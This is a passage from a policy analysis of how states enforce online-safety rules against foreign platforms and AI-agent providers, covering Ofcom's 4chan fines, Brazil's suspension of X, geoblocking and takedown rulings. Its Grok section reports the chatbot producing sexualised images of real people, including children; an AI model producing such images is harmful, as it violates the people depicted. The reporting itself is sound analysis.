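| March 2026 | No effective age checks for pornography | £450,000, plus £500 a day for up to 60 days |
| March 2026 | No adequate assessment of illegal content | £50,000 |
| March 2026 | Missing information in the terms of service | £20,000 |

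The total is £546,000, excluding the daily penalties attached to the March decision. The £6,000 is the most that the October decision allowed, because Ofcom capped that penalty at £100 a day for 60 days, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026), an answer published in March. In the same answer, Ofcom refused to disclose what it had spent on the American lawsuit. The £500 daily rate comes from *Ofcom fines online discussion platform 4chan* (Wilkins, 2026).

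The American case depended on whether anyone could sue Ofcom in an American court. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act generally makes foreign governments and their agencies immune from such suits, with an exception for commercial activity. 4chan argued that the exception applied because Ofcom charges platforms fees. It also argued that in the United States only private parties can lawfully moderate content, so Ofcom was doing a private company's job. Ofcom replied that it was acting as a regulator, and that nobody could sue the Federal Communications Commission, its American counterpart, in London over a regulatory dispute.

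Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026. He agreed that Ofcom's conduct was regulatory, and wrote that the companies were trying to "use American courts as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". Curcio (2026) notes in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* that Contreras did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violate the First Amendment or whether anyone could collect the fines in the United States. The argument about service by email also remains open.

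He did comment on what would happen if Ofcom tried to collect. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes the passages. Preston Byrne is 4chan's lawyer and a campaigner against foreign speech regulation, so the selection is a partisan one, but the judge's own words are clear enough:

- 4chan says it has nothing outside the United States, so Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment there, and 4chan could then "avail themselves of the protection of American courts".
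- American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution. Contreras cited *Matusevitch*, but made the point conditional on 4chan being right about its constitutional claims.
- If a judgment against 4chan were penal, American courts would not necessarily have to enforce it, whether or not it was compatible with the Constitution.

Byrne reads this as a promise of a "chilly reception" for Ofcom. The remarks do not bind a later court, and Byrne says neither side had argued the last point. But they restate settled law, and the last point is the bigger threat to regulators because it has nothing to do with speech. 4chan might lose a First Amendment argument about age checks and still not have to pay the fine.

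Ofcom has little reason to test this. If it sued in an American court, it would give up some of the immunity that won it the September ruling and risk losing on the constitutional question. The GRANITE and HOMEFRONT bills in Congress would remove foreign regulators' immunity in such cases.

After the dismissal, Ofcom asked 4chan again for the £520,000 and sent details of how to pay it, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*. Byrne replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, having earlier told Ofcom that its letters would make good bedding for his hamster. On 20 October Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told a committee of MPs that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that "we won't be able to recover that money".

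### Ofcom's record as an estimate of *p*

Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers by 6 October 2026, worth over £7 million in total. Two providers had paid, and their payments came to £135,000. The figures come from Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee from Ofcom's head of online safety. The share collected is therefore:

£135,000 ÷ £7,000,000 ≈ 1.9%

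The true figure is slightly lower, because the total is more than £7 million. It is very close to the 2% that the earlier model assumed for *p*, the chance that country B ever collects its fine, but it is a crude estimate of *p* for several reasons.

Two of the 11 providers (18%) had paid, but their payments made up about 2% of the total fined because their fines were the smallest. First Time Videos paid £80,000 and the other provider paid £55,000. The nine that had not paid owed an average of more than £760,000 each.

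Of the nine unpaid fines, one was not yet due and another was under appeal, according to Melon Farmers' *Ofcom Watch* (2026), an anti-censorship site that reported on Dawes's evidence. Ofcom has only begun to pursue the others, and a debt that it can't collect this year might become collectable if the company opens a British bank account.

The sample is also unusual. Griffiths wrote that much of Ofcom's early enforcement had concerned small services that pose specific risks, the vast majority of them abroad. By the end of June 2026 Ofcom had fined nine companies that were foreign or did not state where they were based a total of £6.1 million before daily penalties, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a separate answer from August. These figures leave out companies that complied after Ofcom's first letter. Byrne says that Ofcom has written to about 200 American platforms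 and that only four refused, all of them his clients.

Finally, *p* is meant to be the chance that the state can make an unwilling company pay. Griffiths mentions no money that Ofcom has recovered through a foreign court. First Time Videos told Ofcom it would introduce age checks, so it seems to have paid because it wanted to keep doing business in Britain. For a provider that refuses to pay, the evidence so far is compatible with a *p* of zero.

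### Fixing the breach and leaving the bill

The fined providers nevertheless changed their practices far more often than they paid. According to Melon Farmers, Dawes divided the nine that had not paid into groups at the hearing on 20 October.

| What the provider did | Number |
|---|---|
| Added age checks | 2 |
| Geoblocked the UK | 4 |
| Changed nothing | 3 |

Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, quotes Guido Fawkes, a political blog, which gives the same numbers of providers that geoblocked Britain and that changed nothing. First Time Videos also blocked British users while it prepared its age checks, so at least seven of the 11 providers altered their service for British users. In July 2026, for example, Ofcom (2026) fined the provider of fapello.com £630,000 after the site had blocked visitors from Britain. In September Ofcom (2026) announced a fine of £730,000 for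 another pornography provider, which had introduced age checks.

British law gives providers a reason to behave this way. Ofcom can ask a court to order a site blocked only while the site is breaking its duties, and an unpaid fine is not enough. A provider that adds age checks or leaves the British market therefore avoids being blocked, though it still owes the fine. In the earlier model, its cheapest option is then to pay the compliance cost, *C*, and ignore the fine, *F*. Griffiths has suggested that Parliament let Ofcom seek blocking for non-payment alone.

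Ofcom's director of enforcement, Suzanne Cater, told LBC that the regulator does not measure its success by the money it recovers. The figures partly support her, but most of the change consists of sites withdrawing from Britain, which British users can still reach with a VPN.

Griffiths also expects collection to improve as Ofcom turns to larger firms, which are more likely to pay and to have British assets that Ofcom can pursue if they don't. That is plausible, since bailiffs can visit a London office. But large firms can also afford to challenge the decision in court. Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, told MPs at the same hearing that Meta had sued the regulator three times, and that two Ofcom lawyers were in court that week against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X. He also said that X had changed its behaviour (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). With such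 companies, the delay comes before the fine is final, and Ofcom has a good chance of collecting it afterwards.

### A small provider of agents

The companion's provider in country A has more in common with Ofcom's 11 than with Meta. Its chance of having to pay is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, purely for illustration, that country B's regulator has a 90% chance of serving the provider properly, a 95% chance that its decision survives, a 90% chance of a judgment debt, a 30% chance of finding assets abroad, and a 10% chance that a foreign court will release them:

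0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.023

If the regulator did the paperwork for the first three steps in country B perfectly, *p* would rise only to 0.03. If the provider kept enough money in country B, the last two steps would be close to certain and *p* would be about 0.77. If country A's courts became willing to enforce such fines half the time, *p* would be about 0.12. The expected cost of a fine of 5 million would then be nearly 0.6 million, twice the provider's cost of complying.

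The odds of collecting a fine in an American court depend little on which rule the provider broke. A provider might argue that its AI companion's conversation is protected speech, and it would have a much weaker speech argument for an agent that logs in to a bank without naming its provider. But an American court can decline to enforce either fine because it is a penalty, without considering the speech argument.

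Country B could improve its position by giving the bank a right to sue for its losses. A judgment for compensation is not penal, and many American courts would consider enforcing one if they accepted country B's jurisdiction over the provider. A right to sue would help more with the bank rule, where a breach can cause a measurable loss, than with the under-16 rule, where a child's parents would have to put a figure on the harm.

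The people behind a very small provider may also worry less about the fine than about criminal liability. Katten notes that individuals abroad can commit offences under the Online Safety Act and risk arrest if they travel to Britain. A developer who runs a companion agent alone from country A could ignore country B's fine indefinitely, but might have to avoid travelling to country B.

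## Pressure on companies with local assets, staff or customers

A lone developer in country A can ignore a fine from country B and avoid travelling there. A company with an office, bank deposits and a million subscribers in country B has much more to lose, and country B can act against the office, the deposits and the company's access to those subscribers without country A's help.

The earlier model gives a rough estimate of how much a company must have within a state's reach for a fine to make it comply. A state can't seize more than it can find, so the fine is effectively capped at *A*, the value of the provider's assets in country B. In the earlier example, complying costs 0.3 million, and the state has a 0.77 chance of collecting from a provider with money in the country. Ignoring the rules therefore has an expected cost of 0.77 × *A*, which exceeds the cost of complying once *A* reaches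 about 0.4 million. A provider with that much in a local bank account should obey a rule that it would ignore if it kept the money at home. Raising the fine above *A* adds no pressure unless the provider wants to stay in the market.

### The levers

Seizing assets is the most direct method, but the company that owes the fine may not be the one that owns the assets. A platform's local subsidiary often only sells advertising, while a company in Dublin or California runs the service. Courts in many countries won't make one company pay another's debts just because they share an owner, so a regulator needs a law that makes the whole group liable. The Online Safety Act allows this in some cases.

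Threatening to jail local staff creates a different kind of pressure, because a company can reimburse an employee for a fine but not for time in jail. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for its replies to information notices, who can face prosecution if the company ignores them. India's 2021 rules require platforms with more than five million registered users there to appoint a chief compliance officer who lives in India and can face prosecution for the company's breaches.

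Some states require foreign services to create a local presence. Turkey's 2020 law told social networks with more than a million daily users in the country to appoint a local representative. Companies that refused faced fines, then a ban on selling advertising to Turkish companies, and finally a court order to slow their service by up to 90%. Facebook, YouTube and TikTok complied before or around the time the advertising bans started. Twitter held out until March 2021, two months into its ban. The GDPR also requires representatives, but enforces the rule only with fines. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms, goes somewhat further, because regulators can hold the representative itself liable for the service's breaches.

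A fine based on worldwide revenue can be much larger than anything the company earns locally. Suppose a platform makes 5% of its revenue in Britain. Ofcom's maximum, 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, could then equal two years of British revenue. Such a fine gives a company good reason to comply beforehand. Once the company owes it, though, the company has to choose between paying and leaving. If *V* is what it expects to earn by staying, it should pay only if

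*F* < *V* + *A*

because leaving costs it both the future earnings and whatever the state seizes. For the provider in the model, with *F* = 5, local assets of 0.5 and earnings after compliance of 0.7 a year, staying pays only if it expects more than six further years in the market. A regulator that wants the provider to stay and behave should probably fine it less.

Suspending a service can put pressure on a company that has no local assets, as long as it wants to keep its local customers. In Britain a court has to approve a suspension, and Ofcom (2026) has said that it is unlikely to seek such orders routinely because of their effect on free expression. Brazil's Supreme Court has been more willing to suspend services.

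### X in Brazil

The dispute between X and Justice Alexandre de Moraes began during Brazil's October 2022 election and escalated after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, attacked federal buildings in January 2023. Moraes ordered X to block accounts that he considered a threat to democratic institutions. X's owner, Elon Musk, called him a censor and refused.

On 17 August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened its legal representative with arrest. The closure removed the staff whom the court could pressure, but X kept serving its Brazilian users. Brazil requires businesses operating there to have a legal representative (Agência Brasil, 2024). On 28 August Moraes gave X 24 hours to name one, and X missed the deadline.

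Moraes then froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet company, to cover X's fines. Musk controlled both companies, and Moraes treated them as one economic group. On 30 August he ordered internet providers to block X throughout the country. Anyone who used a VPN to reach it faced a fine of R$50,000 a day, nearly $9,000. A panel of five justices, including Moraes, upheld the suspension a few days later.

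On 11 September he ordered R$18.35 million, most of it Starlink's, transferred from the frozen accounts to the treasury, and then unfroze the accounts, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024).

Many users, including President Lula, moved to the rival networks Threads and Bluesky, though neither came close to X's audience, as Fortune (2024) reported. In mid-September X briefly became available again after a technical change that it called "inadvertent". Moraes threatened further fines, and X went offline again.

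X gave way in late September. It named a lawyer, Rachel de Oliveira Conceição, as its representative and said it had started to block the accounts, according to Interaksyon's *Musk's X gets OK to resume service in Brazil*. Its fines came to about R$28 million ($5.2 million), and it first sent the money to the wrong bank account, according to Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024). Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, after about 40 days, once X had accepted all his demands.

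The order of events suggests that the suspension mattered more than the freeze or the fines. By mid-September the court had R$18.35 million, yet X still had no representative and had not announced that it would block the accounts. It changed course only after some weeks without its Brazilian audience. ABC News' *Elon Musk's X is back in Brazil after its suspension* gives estimates of 20 million to 40 million users, so the fines came to between 13 and 26 cents per user, a small amount for a company that wanted to be in Brazil. However, Moraes used the freeze, the fines and the suspension almost together, and X never explained which of them made it comply.

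### Grok

The next large dispute over X concerned Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI and built into X, where users can ask it to make or edit images. Around New Year 2026, people began asking it to undress women in ordinary photographs, and some of the images showed children. In its first public response, X placed the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

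Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. In mid-January X said it would stop the Grok account on X, worldwide, from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. It would also prevent people from generating such images in countries where they were illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within weeks, after X gave assurances about safeguards.

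X was under pressure from several larger markets at the same time as the blocks, so the blocks alone may not explain its changes. Ofcom contacted the company on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January, and the ICO began to investigate X and xAI on 3 February. Ofcom called X's changes a "welcome development" but kept its case open, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* by the law firm CMS.

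The gap in British law on chatbots limited Ofcom's investigation. Ofcom could pursue X, where users share images, but said in February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. For that service, it could only consider whether xAI was breaking the rules on age checks for pornography.

The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom's researchers tested Grok on X in February and March, using their own accounts and devices. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) cites a separate Reuters report that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when the user said that the person had not consented. Ofcom found that some accounts without age verification could open pornography on X. X fixed the problem immediately when Ofcom raised it.

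On 14 October Ofcom dropped the child-protection part of the case for the time being, without making any finding on it, and narrowed the investigation to illegal content and complaint handling. Ofcom promises another update "later this year" (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Nine months into the investigation, it had not issued a provisional decision, which must come before any fine.

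Indonesia acted within days because its government could order a block directly, whereas Ofcom has to gather evidence, hear from the company and persuade a court. As a middle way, Griffiths has suggested to the House of Lords committee a power to make a provider take interim action in urgent cases, with safeguards. Such an order would suit agents, which can do a great deal of damage in nine months, but it would work only on a provider with some reason to obey.

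### The EU's powers over AI providers

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises general-purpose AI models, gained its enforcement powers under the AI Act. It can demand documents from a model's developer and test the model. The Commission can order the developer to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In October the Commission was still consulting on rules for enforcement, according to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Taha, 2026).

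These powers reach the companion agent only indirectly. Its provider rents a model from another company, and the AI Office could put pressure on that company if it sold the model in Europe. But a model developer's duties concern documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, serious risks such as help with weapons or loss of control. They don't cover whether a 15-year-old may use a companion built on the model. Withdrawing the model would stop the companion, but also every other product that depends on it.

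The EU can also use the Digital Services Act (DSA). In August the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the act because it can search the web to answer a question (Buza and Vaithyanathan 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). The category is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. By the end of January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks the service creates, including risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, and in extreme cases a court can suspend the service temporarily.

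The Commission has used the DSA against Temu, a Chinese-owned shopping site with European customers. In May 2026 it fined Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risk of illegal products on its site. In October it approved Temu's plan to fix this, which gives the company four months to carry out five measures, monitored by an outside auditor.

OpenAI has offices in the EU and a large European business, so it has strong reasons to cooperate in the same way. It is less clear how far the designation covers ChatGPT when it acts as an agent. The Commission classified the service based on its web search, and an agent that fills in a visa form or moves money may not search the web. A companion chatbot with 50,000 European users is far too small to be designated, so enforcement falls mainly to national regulators.

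### Ofcom in the High Court

Companies with local offices tend to challenge regulators in local courts. When Ofcom sent information notices to Meta, TikTok and X in February 2026, the three companies went to the High Court in London. 4chan, which has no UK office, ignored Ofcom's request for information.

Ofcom's notices requested six kinds of data, including user numbers, moderation decisions and appeals by British users. X called its notice the most burdensome request it had received from any regulator and said compliance would cost millions of pounds, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). The companies also argued that Ofcom was evading limits set by Parliament. The Act separately provides for transparency reports, which require less and could not have started until June 2026.

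The court dismissed the case on 30 October. One reason, according to the Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026), was that transparency reports exist to publish information, whereas Ofcom wanted the data for its own work and might not be able to publish it lawfully. TikTok had argued that Ofcom decided in 2024 to build a database and looked for a justification later. The judges accepted that Ofcom may have been inclined to ask for the data, but found that it had consulted properly and kept an open mind. They also rejected the complaint that the requests were disproportionate.

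Meta's other case, heard on 13 and 14 October, could matter more. Meta says Ofcom was wrong to base its fees and maximum fines on worldwide revenue. Meta's lawyer called the approach "troubling" and said companies such as Meta could end up paying most of Ofcom's costs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta challenges Ofcom’s online safety fine maths in UK court*). Ofcom answered that the formula sets the maximum fine, not the fine it would impose. The video game maker Epic Games and the trade group CCIA supported Meta's view that only British revenue should count (Figueiredo, 2026, *Meta’s UK online safety fee challenge set for October; interventions accepted*). The children's rights group 5Rights intervened for Ofcom.

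For a platform that earns 5% of its revenue in Britain, Meta's formula would cut the maximum percentage-based fine from two years of British revenue to about five weeks' worth. Some companies could then find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to change an expensive product. The court had not ruled by the end of October.

Litigation of this kind is a drawback of relying on local presence, but if Meta loses, Ofcom can collect. If Ofcom won against 4chan in London, it would still have to find a way to collect from a company abroad.

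### Small markets, absent companies and repressive governments

This leverage favours large markets. X named a representative and paid $5 million to return to Brazil, where it had tens of millions of users, and it probably would not have done so for a country of half a million people. Small states can do better by banning what larger ones already ban, because the company will already have done most of the compliance work. X blocked Grok's revealing images wherever they were illegal, so adding one more small country with such a law probably cost it very little. Small states can also pool their markets. Malta alone could not have made Temu hire an auditor, but the European Commission acts for Malta and 26 other countries.

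Some companies leave a national market rather than obey its rules. With agents, the more common difficulty may be that the company never opens a local office. Social networks open them largely to sell advertising, but a companion agent sold by subscription needs no local salespeople. A careful provider will do without an office if having one exposes its staff to prosecution and its bank account to seizure. A state can respond by requiring foreign providers to appoint a local representative, but this works only if those that refuse lose access to users, as they did under Turkey's law, unlike the GDPR. Such a requirement can also lead to trouble with the host state. The United States has responded to European platform rules with trade threats and visa bans.

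The objection about repression is more serious, because any government can use local staff to put pressure on a foreign company. In September 2021, during a Russian election, Apple and Google removed a tactical-voting app made by allies of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, reportedly after officials threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees. Earlier that year Russia had passed a law, similar on paper to the rules of democratic states, that required large foreign websites to open offices in the country.

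Pressure on local staff can have more serious consequences when their company provides AI agents. A social network can give the police a user's posts and messages, but an agent's provider may also hold logins to the user's other services and a record of everything the agent did for them. An employee who fears arrest could come under pressure to hand over all of this or to change what the agent tells people.

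A state can reduce the danger of such pressure by penalizing the company rather than individuals, letting a law firm act as representative, and requiring an independent court to approve each demand. Each safeguard makes the pressure weaker or slower, as Ofcom's progress on Grok suggests. Brazil is a hard case because its demands came from a court and other justices upheld them, but one judge both issued the orders and punished X for disobeying them, and X said he had threatened its representative with arrest. The suspension seems to have influenced X more than any threat to its staff. That is some evidence that a large democracy can make a company comply without threatening employees, if it is willing to cut off its citizens' access for a month or more.

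## Geoblocking and the reach of takedown orders

A provider that does not want to follow country B's rules can block country B's users itself, which is called geoblocking. Four of the providers that Ofcom fined did this, and Ofcom accepts it as an alternative to the safety measures in the Online Safety Act. Geoblocking is common. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026) cites research that found it at large content delivery networks, which serve web pages for other companies, for nearly all of the 177 countries examined. Some users in a blocked country always get through. Courts have disagreed since 2000 about whether a state can demand more than geoblocking, up to worldwide removal of the material.

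### How a provider guesses a country

A provider infers a user's country from the IP address their device connects from and the information they give at sign-up, because it can't observe where the user is.

| Signal | How it points to a country | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Commercial databases record which network holds each address, and roughly where | A VPN; also roaming, since a phone abroad often keeps an address from its home network |
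| Payment card | The first digits identify the bank that issued it | A card from a foreign bank; a free service asks for no card at all |
| Phone number | It starts with a country code | A foreign number |
| Account data | Billing address, language, time zone, past logins | False details; many languages also span several countries |

OpenAI required users of early versions of ChatGPT to have both an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country, according to *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024).

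Suppose 1,000,000 people in country B want to use the companion agent, and its provider blocks the country by IP address alone. Ten per cent of them use a VPN, and the geolocation database correctly locates 98% of the others.

- VPN users who get through: 100,000
- Other users stopped: 900,000 × 0.98 = 882,000
- Other users whom the database misplaces: 18,000
- Total who get through: 100,000 + 18,000 = 118,000

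A perfect database would still let 100,000 people in, so the provider gains little by buying a better one. It gains more by checking a second signal, such as where the user's payment card was issued. If it also refuses cards from country B's banks, and nine in ten of the 118,000 people have no other card, only 11,800 still get in.

The 10% figure is the weakest part of the calculation. VPN use tends to rise after a block and is probably highest among the people who most want the service, who may well be the 15-year-olds the rule is meant to protect. A block can also affect people outside the country. If the database wrongly places 0.5% of a neighbouring country's 2,000,000 users in country B, 10,000 people lose a service that is legal where they live.

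### What a website learns when an agent calls

These figures assume that the user contacts the service directly. When an agent does so for the user, the website receives the address of the machine running the agent, often in a data centre in another country, instead of the user's. The agent's provider still has the user's address.

This causes two opposite mistakes. A ticket shop in country B that serves only local customers may reject the 15-year-old's agent because it appears to be abroad. And a service that has geoblocked country B may let the same 15-year-old in because a general-purpose agent hosted in country A opened the page, even if the user has no VPN and no intention of getting around the block. If 5% of the non-VPN users in the example reached the companion through such an agent, the block would stop 855,000 × 0.98 = 837,900 people, and 162,100 would get through instead of 118,000.

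Agents that run in the user's browser, as Perplexity's Comet does, cause less trouble for geoblocking because they connect from the user's address. A website can also reject all traffic from known data centres, but this also blocks legitimate agents and many office workers.

### Takedown orders across borders

The legal dispute began in 2000, when two French groups, the anti-racism league LICRA and a union of Jewish students, sued Yahoo in Paris over Nazi memorabilia listed for auction on yahoo.com. French law forbids exhibiting such items. Yahoo replied that it could not tell which of its visitors were French.

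The judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, consulted three experts, who estimated that IP addresses would identify about 70% of French users. They thought that asking users whose location was unclear to declare their nationality would raise the figure to nearly 90%. Gomez also pointed out that Yahoo already showed French visitors advertisements in French. In November 2000 he in effect ordered a geoblock that he knew some French users would still get past. He gave the company three months to make the auctions inaccessible from France, with a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day after that.

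Yahoo banned Nazi items from its auctions in January 2001, while denying that the order was the reason. It also asked a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable. The court agreed, holding that enforcement would violate the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit threw out that declaration in 2006. Six of its eleven judges voted to dismiss the case, three because they thought the court had no jurisdiction over the French groups and three because they thought the dispute was not ripe for a decision. As a result, no American appeals court has ruled on whether the order was enforceable, and the 4chan judgment left a similar question open twenty years later.

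#### Google and Datalink

Equustek, a small Canadian company, makes devices that let industrial machines communicate with each other. It accused a former distributor, Datalink, of selling copies of them. Datalink left British Columbia, ignored court orders and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed hundreds of Datalink's pages from google.ca, but Datalink moved its goods to new pages. Equustek then obtained a court order requiring Google to stop listing Datalink's websites anywhere in the world.

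Canada's Supreme Court upheld the worldwide order against Google by seven votes to two on 28 June 2017 (Tomlinson, *Google Inc v Equustek Solutions, Supreme Court upholds worldwide Google blocking injunction*, 2017). An order limited to google.ca would have done little, because most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada and Canadians could switch to google.com, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Supreme Court of Canada grants worldwide injunction* (2017). The majority also thought the order would barely inconvenience Google, which could make the change from one place. If the order conflicted with foreign law, Google could ask the Canadian court to vary it (Law Times, *Injunction with worldwide effect*). The two dissenting judges objected that Google had done nothing wrong and that nobody had shown the order would work.

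Google instead went to a federal court in California, where a judge blocked enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States in November 2017. The judge relied on Section 230, the American statute that protects websites from liability for other people's content. Equustek did not appear. Google then asked the court in British Columbia to lift the order, and lost. The Canadian judge reasoned that Google could delist the websites without breaking American law, which only prevented anyone from forcing it to do so in an American court.

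#### Two rulings from Luxembourg

The EU's Court of Justice decided two cases on the reach of removal orders within ten days of each other in 2019. The first concerned the "right to be forgotten", under which people can ask a search engine to drop certain results for their name. The French privacy regulator, the CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 for removing such results only from its European sites. Google had offered to also hide them from anyone whose IP address placed them in the complainant's country.

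The Court held that EU law did not require worldwide removal. Many countries have no right to delisting, or balance it differently against the public's interest in information, and the legislation did not show that the EU meant to strike that balance for them. Google still had to delist in every member state and take measures that prevented or at least seriously discouraged people in the EU from finding the links through its foreign sites. The Court also left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing these interests themselves.

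In the second case, a Facebook user had called Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, a "corrupt oaf", among other things. She wanted Facebook to remove the post and others like it. The Court held that the EU's e-commerce directive does not stop a national court from ordering worldwide removal, provided that the order respects international law. It gave no guidance on what international law allows. The judgment is much narrower than Equustek because the Court removed one obstacle to a worldwide order but did not say that an Austrian court should make one. The insults would be lawful political speech in many of the countries such an order would cover.

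#### The Sydney stabbing video

On 15 April 2024 a man stabbed a bishop during a service in Sydney, and an 11-second video of the attack spread online. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, ordered X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove 65 posts containing the video. X geoblocked the posts in Australia. Meta and Reddit had entirely deleted the posts identified to them, according to eSafety's *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing*. The Commissioner asked the Federal Court to make X hide the posts from everyone, because Australians with a VPN could still watch the video.

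In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp*, Kennett (2024) agreed with the regulator that the geoblock had not removed the posts, because the Act protects everyone physically in Australia, whatever IP address they use. But the Act requires only reasonable steps. Although deleting the posts would have been a reasonable choice for X and would not have broken American law, requiring X to delete them was different, because the Commissioner would then decide what people all over the world could see. Kennett thought this would conflict with the "comity of nations", the respect that states owe one another's authority, and that other countries would probably ignore or disparage such an order. Experts for both sides agreed that no American court would enforce it.

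He refused to extend the temporary order on 13 May, and the Commissioner dropped the court case in June. The ruling was interim and made over a weekend. A&O Shearman's *Australia cannot censor the global internet* points out that it did not settle what "all reasonable steps" covers.

### Worldwide orders or national ones

A worldwide order also covers people who get past a geoblock, so the 118,000 who do so in the example could not reach the deleted material. Datalink's sales abroad cost Equustek money just as its Canadian sales did. Removal takes little extra work for a platform that already deletes posts worldwide under its own rules.

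The main argument against worldwide orders is that every state could claim the same power. If each government could remove what it dislikes for everyone, users would be left with only what all governments tolerate. Kennett noted the concern that various regimes might use such a power, not all for benign purposes. In the 1990s, Goldsmith answered this fear by arguing that a website need worry only about states that can enforce their laws against it. But a company like Google has offices in dozens of countries, so many states can do that.

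Worldwide orders are easiest to defend when nearly every country forbids the conduct and the harm crosses borders, as with counterfeit goods. Country B's under-16 rule is among the hardest cases. If the companion has 50 million would-be users, 1 million of them in country B, a worldwide order would make the other 49 million go through an age check to catch the 118,000 people who get past the geoblock, most of whom are adults.

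The bank rule hardly raises this problem. The agent's provider may not know where its user is, but it knows which website the agent is about to open, so it can keep the agent off the websites of country B's banks or have it identify itself there. A VPN makes no difference, and the order affects foreigners only when they use a bank in country B.

### AI services behind a geoblock

Italy was the first large test. On 31 March 2023 its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI, which had a representative in Europe but no office in the EU, blocked Italian users itself. It restored access on 28 April after making changes.

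To study Italy's ChatGPT ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that software releases by Italians with an employer or other affiliation fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. People still cite this figure, but the economists have replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used over 36,000 users, added Spain, and found no significant effect on overall output. It also found that less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to record output in the first two working days. A different study, *Beyond Code* (2025), found an 8.7% drop in productivity in the first week, so the ban's effect on work remains unsettled.

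The evidence of evasion is the same in both versions of the paper. Google searches for VPNs in Italy rose by 52 points on the first working day and averaged about 21 points above the expected level that week, on an index that scales searches against their own peak. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-detect entrances to a network that hides a user's address, rose by about 9%. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use. The searches faded within days, which could mean that people had found a way in or had given up.

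#### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

Bao and colleagues measured use more directly. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of scientific abstracts and trained a classifier to tell them from the originals, partly by words such as "delve" that early ChatGPT overused. They ran the classifier on about 340,000 preprints (papers posted before publication) from 2019 to 2024.

By August 2023 the classifier flagged ChatGPT use in about 22% of preprints from China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, against 11% from countries with legal access. There had been no significant difference in the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and the gap appeared before China's first major domestic chatbot opened to the public. Use was also about two percentage points higher where ChatGPT was unavailable when the researchers compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. They made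 this comparison to test whether Chinese scientists wanted help with English more than others did, which could have produced the gap even if the block held many of them back.

That comparison can't fully rule out differences in demand, since over 80% of the preprints without legal access came from China. Scientists also have unusually good reasons to get around a block, as Bao and colleagues acknowledge. Students may be easier to deter. Two Chinese students interviewed for *Between Regulation and Accessibility* (2025) had never used ChatGPT because they had no VPN or overseas account, while every participant had used domestic chatbots. A block probably works better when people have a legal substitute.

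#### Fraudulent accounts

Newer evidence comes from Anthropic, which does not sell its Claude models in China and wants that geoblock to hold. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

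The numbers have since grown. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another group. Moonshot, another Chinese company, used 5,380 accounts, most of them apparently in Singapore and Japan. These are Anthropic's own attributions, and they cover only the accounts it caught.

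Anthropic now requires proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans those that fail the check. This works best against bulk use, which is easier to notice. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A 15-year-old who chats with an AI companion through a VPN looks like any other customer, and the companion's provider has less reason to check because the teenager pays for a subscription.

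### Companion chatbots in Australia

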